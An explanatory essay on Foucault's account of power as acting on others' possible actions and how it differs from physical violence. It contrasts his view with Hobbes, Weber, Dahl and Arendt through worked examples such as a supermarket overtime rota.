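# Foucault on power as structuring other people's possible actions, and how it differs from physical force

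## Earlier definitions of power and where Foucault's account comes from

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who taught at the Collège de France in Paris and wrote about madness, medicine, prisons and sexuality. Late in life he defined the exercise of power as acting on what other people do or may do, and he separated it from physical force. For example, a guard who wants someone out of a room can use force and carry them through the door, which would work even if they were asleep. The guard can also try to get them to walk out by ordering them to go, threatening a fine, switching off the heating or mentioning that the last bus leaves in ten minutes. These methods work only if the person then leaves, and someone threatened with a fine could stay and pay it.

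Most older definitions of power cover both physical force and the structuring of other people's possible actions, without distinguishing the two. Three of these definitions recur throughout the literature, and knowing them makes Foucault's account easier to follow.

### Hobbes, Weber and Dahl

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined power in terms of one person and that person's aims. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) defined a man's power as his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". Some of these means are natural, such as unusual strength, prudence or eloquence. Others, which Hobbes called instrumental, include riches, reputation and friends, which people gain through their natural powers or by luck and then use to gain more. A guard's muscles and uniform would therefore both count as power. Having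 servants or friends is also power, because their strengths add to one's own. Hobbes recognized that some power depends on what others believe. A reputation for power is itself power, he wrote, because it attracts people who need protection.

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whether that probability rests on charm, money, a gun or anything else. Weber thought this too broad for sociology and preferred a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, which English translators render as "imperative control", "rulership" or "authority". *Herrschaft* is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. It requires at least some willing submission, so a guard who can only drag people out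 has *Macht* but not *Herrschaft*.

That distinction is close to Foucault's, but Weber based it on commands. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel does not thereby exercise *Herrschaft* in his sense, because it gives them no orders that they obey as orders. Foucault's later idea of government covers any directing of other people's conduct, so it includes what the bank does.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wanted something that researchers could measure. According to Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B "to do something that B would not otherwise do". A man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left at a junction where it normally goes straight ahead does have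 power. Dahl then put this into figures. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the act if A intervenes, and p₂ the probability if A does not. The amount of A's power, which he labelled M after *Macht*, is the difference:

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl measures A's power over B by M, the change that A's action makes in the probability that B will do something. Suppose that a student, Jones, has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves that chance unchanged, M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a son goes swimming because his father asked him to mow the lawn. Dahl noted that M does not depend on what A intended. He also admitted that M can't rank people by their overall power, because nobody has a valid way to combine the change in probability with the number of people affected and the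 kind of act involved.

The formula is useful, but it doesn't separate physical force from threats, a distinction Foucault would add. If a person in the guard's room would have left anyway one time in ten, carrying them out makes their departure certain, so M is 0.9. A frightening enough threat also makes it certain and gives the same value. A defender of Dahl can reply that he wrote about what B *does*, and that a person being carried does nothing. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but the calculation doesn't use that distinction.

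Philosophers often sort such definitions into power-over, meaning power over other people, and power-to, meaning the ability to bring about outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) puts Weber and Dahl under power-over, and Hobbes and the political theorist Hannah Arendt under power-to. Arendt defined power as the human ability to act in concert. Some writers treat power-over as a kind of power-to, the ability to impose one's will on others, while others think the word has two meanings and no single account can cover both. Foucault's definition falls under power-over. He used a separate word, "capacity", for the ability to act on things, a choice that is still disputed.

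### Why Foucault took up power

In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1982) stated that the general theme of his research was the subject rather than power, and that his goal for twenty years had been to write a history of how human beings in Western culture become subjects. He used "subject" in two senses: a person subject to someone else's control, and a person tied to an identity through conscience or self-knowledge.

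He had studied three ways this happens. Sciences turn people into objects of knowledge, as linguistics does with speakers and economics with labourers. What he called "dividing practices" separate the mad from the sane, the sick from the healthy and criminals from "good boys". People also turn themselves into subjects, for instance when they learn to recognise themselves as having a sexuality.

Foucault turned to power because each of these processes involves some people acting on others, and he found no good tools for studying that. Economics covered relations of production, and linguistics covered relations of meaning. The existing models of power were either legal, about what makes power legitimate, or institutional, about what the state is. Neither kind helps much in studying the relation between a psychiatrist and a patient. So he asked how people exercise power and what happens when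 they do, and he put off asking what power is, because that question already suggests that power is a thing with an origin and an essence. He said he was offering neither a theory nor a methodology.

### The pictures of power he rejected

Foucault rejected the view that power is a possession. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), a history of the prison, he wrote that power is "exercised rather than possessed" and is the overall effect of the positions that people hold towards one another. In *The History of Sexuality*, volume 1 (1976), he wrote that power is not something people acquire, seize, share or let slip away. Hendricks's course notes, *Michel Foucault* (2014), reproduce a passage from his 1976 lectures that describes individuals as relays through which power passes, and who both submit to it and exercise it.

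The 1976 book describes how nineteenth-century doctors advised parents to watch their children for signs of sexual behaviour. Eventually psychiatrists, through their dealings with the child, were questioning the sexuality of the adults. A list of who had power (parents, doctors) and who lacked it (children) would have missed this reversal. In *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, the Weber scholar Andreas Anter credits the German sociologist with breaking from Hobbes's view of power as a kind of good that people own, and remarks that Foucault argues in much the same way. The likeness is partial. For Weber, power is the probability of getting one's way, which exists even when nobody is trying, whereas Foucault held that power exists only when someone puts it into action.

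Foucault spent far more of the 1976 book on the picture of power as law and prohibition. On this view, power lays down a rule, sorts conduct into permitted and forbidden, and punishes, so it can only stop things from happening. He thought it strange that societies with so many inventive means of directing people should recognise power only as prohibition. Part of his explanation was that people tolerate power better when they see it as a mere limit on their freedom. He called this self-evident and hardly argued for it. His historical explanation is stronger. European monarchies grew up among warring feudal lords and won acceptance as arbiters who would forbid private war and settle disputes by law. Eighteenth-century critics complained that kings broke the law, and nineteenth-century critics that the law was a cover for the violence of a few, but both groups assumed that power ought to take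 a lawful form. In political thought, Foucault concluded, "we still have not cut off the head of the king". Since the eighteenth century, meanwhile, methods of power had spread that rely on technique, control and standards of what is normal, and a theory built on law explains little about them.

In the third picture, power is the product of consent. Hobbes wrote that the greatest human power is that of a commonwealth, which combines the powers of most men, "united by consent, in one person". In the 1982 essay Foucault denied that power is by nature a transfer of rights, or the power of everyone delegated to a few. He allowed that earlier consent may help a relationship of power to start or to last, but consent does not describe how the power is exercised. A worker's agreement to take a job, for example, explains very little about what the foreman then does all day.

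Foucault wrote that people who exercise power can hardly do without violence or consent, and often use both, but that neither is the basic nature of power. He wrote this in 1982, but in *Discipline and Punish* he had already described a calculated, physical control over bodies that uses neither weapons nor terror.

Some of these arguments apply more widely than others. *Foucault* (2024), an overview on Critical Legal Thinking, finds Foucault ambivalent about whether his remarks apply to power in general or only to its modern forms. His argument against treating power as law is largely historical, since he granted that this model had been useful, if incomplete, for describing monarchies. His 1982 remarks on consent and violence concern any exercise of power in any society, so a reader who doubts his history of Europe can still accept them.

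### From war to government

Foucault's vocabulary for power changed considerably between 1975 and 1982. In *Discipline and Punish* he proposed "a perpetual battle" as the model for power relations, in place of a contract or a conquest. In *The History of Sexuality* he defined power as a multiplicity of "force relations" that constant struggle transforms, strengthens or reverses. This language drew on the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's saying that war is the continuation of politics by other means. In his 1976 lecture course, *Society Must Be Defended*, Foucault asked whether to reverse the saying and treat politics as the continuation of war. According to the Collège de France's summary of the course, he traced old narratives of conquest and race war, notably those of the French nobleman Boulainvilliers, and understood power and resistance through the logic of struggle instead of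 law.

Foucault never fully endorsed the hypothesis that power is a form of war. In his 1976 book, he suggested that people can code force relations partly as war and partly as politics, and that either strategy can turn into the other. Asked about the hypothesis in an interview from the same years, he declined to give a definite yes or no. The philosopher Johanna Oksala argues in *Foucault, Politics, and Violence*, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that he entertained it only in 1975 and 1976, then rejected it and moved on to "governmentality", his term for the reasoning and techniques used to govern people. Her reading seems right, given how much he hedged at the time.

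Foucault developed the replacement in his next lectures. In the 1978 course, *Security, Territory, Population*, he examined the Christian pastor, who leads a flock towards salvation while looking after each member, and who has to know what goes on in their minds. The 1979 course, published in English as *The Birth of Biopolitics* (2008), dealt with liberal and neoliberal ways of governing. War is a poor model for such cases because each side in a war, as he put it in 1982, aims to make it impossible for the other to go on fighting. A pastor, teacher or doctor needs the other person to keep acting, but in a particular way.

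Foucault's "The Subject and Power" appeared in 1982 as an afterword to a book about him by Hubert Dreyfus and Paul Rabinow. In it he treated power less as a clash between two adversaries than as government, in the word's sixteenth-century sense, which covered directing children, souls, families and the sick as well as states. He called this way of acting "neither warlike nor juridical". In the 1970s he had used a war model of power to attack the legal one, and now he gave up the war model too.

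Struggle remained part of Foucault's account, but by 1982 he treated it as the limit of power, whereas in 1975 it had been his model for power. He wrote in the same essay that any relationship of power may turn into open confrontation, and that a confrontation may settle into stable means of directing people. If everyone in the guard's room refuses to move and starts throwing chairs, the guard no longer directs what they do and can only react.

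The last of the main texts is an interview from January 1984, five months before Foucault died. In it he distinguished ordinary relations of power from what he called states of domination, where the relation has become so fixed and one-sided that the weaker party has very little room to act otherwise. He also conceded that he may not have spoken clearly about power or used the right words when he first took an interest in it.

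## How one action structures what other people can do

Foucault set out his account of power in the second half of "The Subject and Power", under the heading "How Is Power Exercised?" He wrote this half in French and the first half in English. Villadsen (2024), in *'The Subject and Power' – Four Decades Later*, cites the philosopher Paul Patton's suggestion that the French half dates from after 1978, when Foucault had begun to lecture on government.

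### Capacity, communication and power

Foucault began by distinguishing power from capacity and communication, which people often confuse with it. Capacity is the ability to change, use, consume or destroy things, and it comes from the body or from tools, such as a carpenter's skill and her saw. Communication conveys information through language or other signs. Power, in the sense he wanted to analyse, holds between people or groups and consists of actions that bring about other actions. He added that one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

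Communication is harder to separate from power than capacity is. Foucault conceded that communicating is always a way of acting on another person, but he held that its effects on power are not simply an aspect of passing on information. For example, a friend who tells a woman that there is another train at ten is being kind, but an employer who tells her the same thing because he wants her to work late is hinting that she should stay.

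Foucault thought that the three always overlap and that people use each as a means to the others. Building a wall takes capacity, shared instructions and somebody to assign the tasks. Information changes what each party knows, and therefore what each can get the other to do. A revised translation in the collection *Power* includes a sentence, missing from the 1982 English version, saying that people exercise power to a very great extent by producing and exchanging signs. In a footnote, Foucault compared his division with one by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished domination, communication and goal-directed activity. Foucault took these to be "transcendentals", roughly conditions that experience presupposes, whereas his own three are relations that a historian can trace in a particular place.

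Foucault's example is a school, whose rooms, rules, activities and staff roles make up what he called a "block" of capacity, communication and power. Pupils acquire abilities such as reading or long division through lessons, questions, orders and marks that show each pupil's level and worth. The staff also keep them in the building, watch them, reward and punish them, and rank them in a hierarchy. A single test result can involve capacity, communication and power at once. It depends on what a girl can do with fractions, her parents learn from it how she compares with others, and the school uses it to decide whether she may join a harder class next year.

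Foucault called such blocks "disciplines", stretching the word a little, and noted that they differ in emphasis. Monasteries and penitentiaries emphasize obedience, workshops and hospitals emphasize the task, and apprenticeships emphasize communication. Armies may emphasize all three, with redundant signs of rank. When he wrote about the disciplining of Europe since the eighteenth century, he meant that the people in charge had looked for more rational and economical ways of fitting production, communication and power together, not that people had grown more obedient or that societies had all come to resemble barracks.

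### Acting on actions

Foucault wrote that a relationship of power is a way of acting that "does not act directly and immediately on others". It acts on their actions, including those they are already performing and those that may arise later. He contrasted this with a relationship of violence, which acts on a body or a thing. A landlord who raises the rent acts on his tenant's present action of living there and on actions the tenant may not have thought of yet, such as taking in a lodger.

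Foucault defined power in two ways that do not quite match. In one sentence of the 1982 translation, power is a way in which certain actions "modify" others. In another, it is a way in which they "may structure the field of other possible actions". The first wording suggests that the other person must end up acting differently, while the second requires only a change in that person's options. If a shopkeeper installs a camera, a customer who never meant to steal buys her bread as before, but stealing has become riskier for her. On Dahl's measure, the shopkeeper has no power over her in this respect, because the probability that she steals remains zero. On Foucault's second wording, the shopkeeper has acted on one of her possible actions. The second wording seems better, since Foucault also described power as a whole structure of actions bearing on possible actions.

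Foucault then listed the ways power works: "it incites, it induces, it seduces, it makes easier or more difficult". At the extreme, it "constrains or forbids absolutely". The revised translation adds that power makes actions more or less probable, which is close to what Dahl measured. Foucault did not define each verb, but a school can illustrate them. A head teacher who wants older pupils to stay for an evening reading class can put up a chart of who has attended, offer a free meal, or let it be known that the most interesting people go. She can move the school bus to a later time, which makes staying easier and going home harder. She can also forbid anyone to leave before six.

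Prohibition comes last on this list, as the extreme case. The legal picture of power that Foucault had attacked in 1976 treated all power as prohibition. A pupil who is absolutely forbidden to leave can still climb out of a window, which is presumably why Foucault still counted forbidding as a way of acting on someone who acts.

### Conduct and government

Foucault thought the word "conduct" suited this relation because it has two senses. In French, *conduire* means to lead or drive and *se conduire* means to behave. English has both senses too, as in "conducting an orchestra" and "good conduct". Someone who exercises power leads other people, more or less strictly, and those people behave within a more or less open range of possibilities. The revised translation condenses this into the phrase "conduct of conducts", while the 1982 version has a clumsier clause about guiding the possibility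 of conduct. Villadsen treats the phrase as Foucault's definition of government, although in the essay it describes the exercise of power. The difference is small, because Foucault explained power in terms of government in the next lines.

Foucault revived an old, broad sense of "govern", meaning "to structure the possible field of action of others". A person's field of possible action is what they could do in a situation, including how difficult each option would be and what would probably result from it. Governing in this sense requires no legal authority. It need not be fully planned, since Foucault included ways of acting that are only "more or less considered or calculated". A mother who always puts the fruit bowl on the table and the biscuits on a high shelf is governing her children a little, even if she has never thought about it.

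Early modern states did much to structure what people could do. In *Omnes et Singulatim*, Foucault described the seventeenth- and eighteenth-century theory of "police", which then meant a technique of governing that covered far more than catching criminals. In 1611 Louis Turquet de Mayerne presented the Dutch States General with a plan for a well-policed state. Boards in each province would register the occupation of everyone over twenty-five, help widows and orphans, deal with fires and floods, control markets and look after the roads. In the early eighteenth century the French administrator De Lamare listed eleven concerns of the police, among them religion, health, supplies, factories and the poor. Some of this involved prohibitions, but much of it changed what people could do by other means. For example, a new road changes where a farmer can sell his grain without forbidding anything.

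### Consent before and after

Foucault granted that consent may help power to start, but he also wrote that the exercise of power can produce as much acceptance as anyone may wish for. An abbot may direct a monk through the bell that wakes him at three, silence at meals and regular confession, and after ten years the monk may approve of every rule. If the abbot's methods produced that consent, they cannot also consist of it.

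A follower of Hobbes could answer that Hobbes offered consent as the source of rulers' right to govern, not as a description of how they govern. Foucault's argument does not refute that claim, but it gives a reason for caution. If the abbot's methods shaped the monk's approval, that approval is weaker evidence that the methods were right.

### Five things to establish about a case

Foucault accepted that researchers could study power inside a well-defined institution, but he warned against using the institution to explain that power. Much of what happens in an institution serves to keep it going, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that everything does. Tracing power relations back to the institution also means explaining power by power. And since institutions work through rules and an apparatus for applying them, a researcher may see only law and coercion. For example, a supermarket's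 staff handbook may correctly state that overtime is voluntary, but a researcher could still learn very little about power there from that rule.

Foucault said that an analysis of power relations should establish the differences between the parties, the objectives of those who act, the means they use, the institutional forms and the degree of rationalization. A hypothetical case about overtime shows what each one adds.

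Suppose a shelf-stacker has a contract for thirty hours a week at £12 an hour. Now and then the manager asks her to work an extra four hours on a Saturday. If she refuses, she only misses out on £48. Too many people refuse, so the manager brings in a new contract that guarantees only sixteen hours. Saturday work is still voluntary, but each week he hands out the other fourteen hours first to whoever accepted the last Saturday request. He also stops staff from swapping shifts.

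| What she can do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Have thirty guaranteed hours and no overtime | Possible | Gone |
| Swap a shift with a colleague | Possible | Gone |
| Refuse a Saturday shift | Goes without £48 | Goes without £48 and up to £168 of the next week's pay |
| Accept a Saturday shift | Earns £48, loses the Saturday | Earns £48, loses the Saturday, is first in line for fourteen more hours |
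| Quit | Gives up thirty guaranteed hours | Gives up sixteen guaranteed hours |
| Refuse together with everyone else | Possible, with little reason to | Possible, with more reason to |

Two of her options are gone. She can still refuse, but one refusal could now cost her £216, when her normal weekly wage is £360. She can also still quit, and in one respect she would lose less by doing so, because the job now guarantees her less. If everyone refuses on the same Saturday, the manager has nobody to reward and still has shelves to fill. Foucault had such responses in mind when he wrote that a relationship of power may open up a whole field of reactions and "possible inventions".

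Although this case is invented, the practice is real. According to the University of Cambridge, the researcher Alex Wood worked in several London branches of a large supermarket and found that managers combined "flexed-time" contracts with overtime to match shifts to expected demand. Novara Media's *A Regime of 'Flexible Despotism' Reigns Over Retail Work* reports that retail workers who refuse overtime may have their hours cut or their schedules changed. Akira, a worker in California, compared this to a parent punishing a twelve-year-old. The University of Birmingham reports that 16% of workers in the UK and 37% in the US face insecure scheduling, and that the problem is concentrated in retail.

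#### Differences between the parties

Foucault's examples include differences in legal status, wealth, position in production, language and know-how. The manager, not the shelf-stacker, draws up the rota. The company can also wait a week for her answer more easily than she can wait a week for her rent money. Foucault held that such differences are both conditions and results of power. Under the new contract, a worker who refuses twice has less money in the third week, which makes a third refusal harder. Foucault mentions wealth, profits, economic disparities and the economic cost of exercising power in this part of the essay, so Villadsen's description of the essay as almost entirely free of references to the economy does not fit this part well.

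#### Objectives

People may act on others' actions to keep privileges, make profits, exercise official authority or do a job. One rota can serve several of these aims. The company wants profit, while the manager may mostly want full shelves by nine o'clock and no arguments. His motive matters because he might accept volunteers from another branch if he mainly wants full shelves, but not if he mainly wants to be obeyed.

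#### Means

Foucault's means of exercising power include the threat of arms, the effects of speech, economic disparities, and surveillance with or without records. He also asked whether the rules are explicit and whether they can be changed. The manager relies on money and on a record of who said yes. He could post his rule or leave everyone to guess it. In *Powerful times*, Wood concluded from two retail case studies that managers benefit from the ambiguity of flexible scheduling, which gives them an unaccountable means of control. If the rule is unwritten, a worker who loses her hours cannot easily show that it was a punishment. She also has to keep working for the manager's favour because she does not know exactly what will earn it.

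#### Institutional forms

Some power relations rest on a mixture of law, custom and habit, as in a family. Others belong to a relatively closed apparatus with its own buildings, rules and ranks, such as a school or an army, and the state combines many such apparatuses. The supermarket is mostly the closed type, but custom also plays a part. If staff have always helped out before Christmas, the manager may fill his December Saturday shifts without using the new contract.

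#### Degree of rationalization

Foucault used "rationalization" to mean how far people have worked out their methods, given how effective and certain the results are, how much money the methods take and how much resistance they meet. His explanation is about technique, although Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, takes the word to refer to attempts to justify power. A manager who cuts someone's hours in a temper has hardly rationalized anything. The new contract is more elaborate. It works every week without a quarrel, and it costs the company little because the company would have paid for the fourteen hours anyway. Its main drawback is likely to be resentment, which may later lead to resignations or a call to the union.

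### Whether the definition is too wide

Nearly everything people do around others changes what those others can do. A shopper who buys the last loaf, for example, removes an option from the next customer. If such acts are exercises of power, the word doesn't seem to distinguish them from other social acts. Foucault came close to accepting this when he wrote that the possibility of acting on other people's actions is "coextensive with every social relationship", and that a society without power relations "can only be an abstraction".

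Foucault rejected the conclusion that nothing can be done about power relations. Other people's actions will always affect what the shelf-stacker can do, but it does not follow that one man must be able to give or withhold fourteen hours of her week. He thought this made it more politically necessary to analyze how a given relation came about, what makes it strong or fragile, and what it would take to change or abolish it.

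Foucault denied that power relations add up to one system. They overlap, limit each other and sometimes cancel out. Suppose a manager wants an employee to work on Saturdays. If her father expects her at home that day, he works against the manager. If her landlord wants the rent on Friday, he works in the manager's favour, even if the landlord and the manager have never met. Foucault called the state the most important form of power in contemporary societies, and said that all the others must in some way refer to it. He thought this was because states have brought more and more power relations under their control, which does not require the state to have created them.

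This answers the charge of fatalism, but it does not explain why buying a loaf and redesigning a rota should both count as exercises of power. Foucault's later wording helps somewhat. In the January 1984 interview published in English as *The Ethics of the Concern for Self as a Practice of Freedom*, he described power as a relationship in which "one person tries to control the conduct of the other". This excludes the shopper, who is not trying to control anyone, but it also excludes some cases that matter. Suppose that the company had cut guaranteed hours purely to simplify its payroll, and that refusing overtime became expensive as a side effect. The shelf-stacker's options would be the same as in the table. The 1982 definition fits this case better because it allows for government that nobody has fully calculated. A researcher who wants to understand her situation has good reason to keep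 the wider definition, even though it also covers buying a loaf.

Freyenhagen reviews objections from the 1980s by Nancy Fraser, Charles Taylor and Habermas, who asked how Foucault could tell acceptable forms of power from unacceptable ones. In the 1984 interview, Foucault replied that power is not in itself evil. He saw nothing wrong with a teacher who knows more than her pupils telling them what to do. The problem was how to keep a child from being subject to a teacher's arbitrary and unnecessary authority. He also described an older man who intimidates a younger one at the start of a conversation but by the end is intimidated himself. Such relations are mobile and reversible, unlike states of domination.

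Freyenhagen agrees that very little is needed for a relationship to count as one of power, and he places such relationships on a scale according to how far people can resist or act otherwise and how far they can reverse roles. Open games are at one end and domination is at the other, with techniques of government in between. The relationship between a university professor and a student falls somewhere in the middle, because the student can ignore advice, contest a mark or make a complaint, and student evaluations may affect the professor's promotion. Freyenhagen admits that it is unclear from the texts whether Foucault saw a scale or a sharp boundary. He quotes a 1983 interview in which Foucault wondered whether the distinction between power and domination was partly verbal.

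The scale makes the wide definition much more useful, although it doesn't always give a ranking. Freyenhagen notes that a relationship can be easy to leave even when it is hard to reverse roles within it, and he suggests that marriages between men and women are now often like this. The shelf-stacker is in a similar position if other shops are hiring, since she can quit but will never draw up the manager's rota. Foucault left no rule for weighing ease of leaving against ease of reversing roles. Her old and new contracts are still easy to compare. If a union won back the thirty guaranteed hours, the manager would still decide who worked when and ask her to work Saturdays, but refusing could no longer cost her £168.

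## Where power ends and violence begins

Under either contract, the shelf-stacker can refuse a Saturday shift. If the manager instead locked her in the stockroom on Friday night, she would be in the building on Saturday morning, but he would still have to get her to stack the shelves. Foucault's distinction between power and violence depends on this difference between what someone can do to another person's body and what he can only get that person to do.

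### Foucault's test

Foucault wrote that a relationship of violence "acts upon a body or upon things". It forces, bends, breaks or destroys them, or it "closes the door on all possibilities". The other person need only be passive, and someone who uses violence can respond to resistance only by trying to reduce it. A relationship of power, by contrast, requires that the person subject to it remain, to the very end, someone who acts, and that they have a range of possible responses, including some that nobody foresaw.

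Resistance doesn't show whether a relationship is one of power or physical force. A man may kick while a guard carries him, and a worker may obey an order he resents. The guard's job is easiest if the man does nothing, whereas a manager needs the worker to act. Passivity can also be a tactic. Demonstrators who go limp at a sit-in are refusing an order, and the police then have to lift them, often in front of cameras.

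Foucault rejected the idea that violence is the original form of power and its hidden nature. A guard who orders people to leave a room may use force if they ignore him, but that doesn't make his orders a mild kind of force. If he has to clear the room every night, having people leave when he asks is more useful than removing them by force.

Foucault wrote that using power does not exclude using violence, and that the exercise of power "can pile up the dead" and shelter behind any threat imaginable. Violence can be an instrument of power or a result of it. Since the dead cannot act, this power must be over the living, which Foucault did not spell out but his test requires. A government that shoots ten strikers dead no longer has any power over those ten, but it has drastically changed what the other thousand risk by striking.

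Foucault's distinction between power and violence does not rank acts by how bad they are. A father who yanks his toddler back from the road is using violence in Foucault's sense, because he acts on the child's body and leaves the child no say. Blackmail is an exercise of power, because the victim can still refuse.

### Forbidding absolutely and closing every possibility

Foucault's list of the ways power works ends with constraining or forbidding "absolutely". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his definition, because it sounds very much like violence, which removes all possibilities.

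One solution is to take "absolutely" as describing the rule, which people can still break, as the pupil who climbs out of the window does. This works for forbidding, but less well for constraining, because a constraint that people can ignore is hardly absolute. Another is to count possibilities, so that absolute constraint closes off one course of action and violence closes off all of them. Then almost nothing short of killing or drugging someone would be violence, because even a man being dragged through a doorway by a guard can shout, bite or grab the frame.

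Foucault's wording suggests a better reading, in which an act can be violent even if it leaves the victim something to do. He lists closing off every possibility after an "or", as one form of violence alongside forcing and breaking. An act is violent because it works on the body. We can then ask whether each of its effects would have happened whatever the person decided. The guard would have removed the man from the room whatever the man decided, but the man could still choose whether to keep quiet on the way out. If he keeps quiet because the guard has threatened to twist his arm, the guard has exercised power over him while carrying him.

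Foucault spoke of relationships, not separate effects, so distinguishing violence from power by their effects is an interpretation. Torsten Menge, a philosopher at Northwestern University in Qatar, reads the distinction similarly. In *Violence and the materiality of power* (2019), he says that people usually use "violence" for the physical effects of actions on bodies and things, and "power" for effects on what other people do or might do. A single event can have both kinds of effect.

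### Five cases

#### Dragging someone out

Dragging someone away is the simplest case of violence. In *Noumenal Power* (2015), the German philosopher Rainer Forst gives the similar example of someone who handcuffs a person and carries them away. The handcuffed person isn't doing anything, so Forst concludes that this is no longer an exercise of power. He adds that looking at such an act in isolation is artificial, because people usually use physical force to frighten the victim or impress those watching. After a guard drags one man out, the man may go quietly next time, and twenty onlookers may leave without being forced.

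#### Locking a door

If a guard locks a man in a room, the man stays there whatever he decides, and the same would be true if a timer turned the key. Foucault called the similar situation of a slave in chains a physical relationship of constraint. But the man in the room can still sleep, shout, try the window or offer a bribe. If the guard promises to open the door if the man signs a confession, the lock also becomes a means of getting him to sign. He still has a choice about signing, though a very bad one.

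Locking people out is often different. A woman who finds the library locked can go home or to a café. The librarian has removed one of her options without confining her. This is closer to the manager stopping staff from swapping shifts.

#### A gunman's threat

Foucault listed the threat of arms among the means of exercising power, though many people would call an armed robbery violent even if the robber never fires. A gunman who says "give me your wallet" needs his victim to hand it over, and the victim could refuse or run. As Forst puts it, pointing a gun at someone gives them a reason to act, provided that they take the threat seriously. If the gunman instead shoots the victim and takes the wallet from his jacket, he gets the same money by violence.

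Forst also considers a kidnapper whose threats no longer work, because the family won't pay or the hostage laughs at him. The kidnapper can still kill the hostage, but Forst regards killing the hostage as a sign that he has lost his power. Forst is right about the hostage and this family. However, the killing may give the kidnapper power over the next family, who will have heard about it and will take his threats seriously.

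#### Public torture

Foucault's examples of violence include breaking someone on the wheel, a method of execution in which the executioner needed nothing from the condemned man. When an interrogator tortures someone for a name, the pain acts on the victim's body, but only the victim can say the name, so the interrogator has to stop now and then to let him speak. During these pauses the interrogator relies on a threat, as the gunman does.

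The effects on onlookers can be much larger. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault described public execution as a ceremony that restored the king's authority after a crime had injured it. Menge explains how this could work by drawing on what the American scholar Elaine Scarry wrote about torture in 1985. Extreme pain stops the victim from speaking for himself, so the torturers can decide what the scene means. They make him submit, or at least appear to submit. Because submitting is an action, their superior strength now looks like power over someone who obeys, which Scarry called a "fiction of power".

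Menge thinks an audience can make the fiction partly true. People who watch without objecting are going along with the display, and each can see the others doing the same. In the early twentieth century, photographs and films of lynchings circulated widely in the United States. The historian Amy Louise Wood, whom Menge cites, argues that they gave white viewers a sense of racial dominance. The pictures continued to affect how other people behaved after the victims had died.

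Such displays can also fail. Foucault noted that torture in eighteenth-century France often made crowds pity the victim and sometimes led to revolt. Later, American campaigners used images of police violence against Black people to seek prosecutions and argue for civil rights laws. The injuries are the same however the audience reacts, so a researcher cannot judge from physical harm alone how much power someone has gained by inflicting it.

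#### A wall

A wall stops a walker's body whatever she wants, so it looks like violence by Foucault's test. But it never physically stops most people, because they see it or know about it and take another route. For them it works like the later school bus, since both make one thing impossible or difficult and leave people to choose among the rest.

Walls also last, a point Menge takes from the sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, who compared human societies with troops of baboons in 1981. Baboons have ranks and alliances, but they can maintain them only face to face. Their ties are always decaying, so each animal has to keep working out who leads, who follows and who must step aside. Humans can settle such matters for longer with walls, uniforms and written contracts. A wall around a garden marks it as private without a daily argument, and may still do so after its builder dies,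 though it usually needs some help, such as guards, cameras or somebody to repair it.

### Whether violence can create power

Hannah Arendt, who defined power as the ability to act in concert, separated it from violence more sharply than Foucault did. In *On Violence* (1970), she called the two opposites and said that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it". Oksala (2010), in *Violence and the Biopolitics of Modernity*, explains that Arendt was writing against Jean-Paul Sartre and Frantz Fanon, who in her view glorified violence. She was also attacking the belief, which she found among theorists on both left and right, that violence is simply the ultimate kind of power.

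Menge finds two arguments in Arendt's work. The first is that power comes from people talking, persuading each other and making promises. Violence can prevent these activities, and can sometimes remove a tyrant who prevents them, but it can't replace them. The second is that violence is a means to an end, and Arendt feared that a group which relies on it will stop discussing its ends and think only about what works. She had seen revolutions that set out to end domination reproduce it.

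Arendt's view of the gunman is far from Foucault's. Maze (2018), in *Towards an Analytic of Violence*, quotes her remark that "out of the barrel of a gun grows the most effective command", but never power. For Foucault, the gunman has exercised power over anyone who obeys that command. Much of this disagreement is about what "power" means. Arendt meant something that a group has when its members support one another, and a robber and his victim are not such a group.

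A disagreement remains about whether violence can help to create a group that acts together. Arendt pointed out that even a ruler who governs by torture needs willing secret police and informers. Menge accepts this and uses a robber to make a similar point against people who equate power with violence. A robber who succeeds only because nobody happened to step in was lucky, and he has no reliable power over others unless people back him, tolerate him or are unlikely to challenge him. Menge reads Hobbes the same way. Without a state, a strong man may force his neighbour to do something once, but he can't stop others from overpowering him next week.

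These arguments show that violence is neither the same as power nor sufficient for it. Arendt concluded that the two are opposites, but this does not follow. Violence could still be part of power, just as flour is part of bread but is not bread on its own. Menge finds the same faulty inference in Arendt's remarks on concentration camps. Arendt was right that everyone falls silent where violence rules absolutely, but this doesn't show that violence is marginal in politics where it does not.

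Menge also thinks that Arendt underestimated material things. She compared laws to walls, and accepted that people need houses and city walls before they can meet and deliberate. But she did not think that such things shape how people deal with each other once they meet. Menge cites the sociologist John Law on the fifteenth-century Portuguese empire, which relied on ships and navigational instruments to communicate with people thousands of miles away. Promises alone could not have held it together. Arendt herself admitted that promises are not enough to make a political order last.

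A defender of Arendt could reply that lynching photographs united white viewers only because they already shared racist beliefs, which they had learned by talking. The examples do not rule this out. Menge says that violence never creates power by itself but can contribute to it, depending on the type of violence and the setting. This is easier to defend than Arendt's claim that violence never contributes, and it fits Foucault's sentence about piling up the dead.

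It also avoids a serious problem with Arendt's view. To keep politics free of violence, she had to exclude most material needs from it. Oksala notes that this turns poverty, sexuality and gender into economic, biological or technical questions. Menge adds that Arendt's view does little to explain how policing and the layout of American cities help maintain racial hierarchies.

### Whether discipline is force

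The German philosopher Axel Honneth thought that Foucault had failed to distinguish power from violence. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault wrote about timetables, drills, inspections and other ways of training people. Honneth read this account as describing only "a one-sided rule of force".

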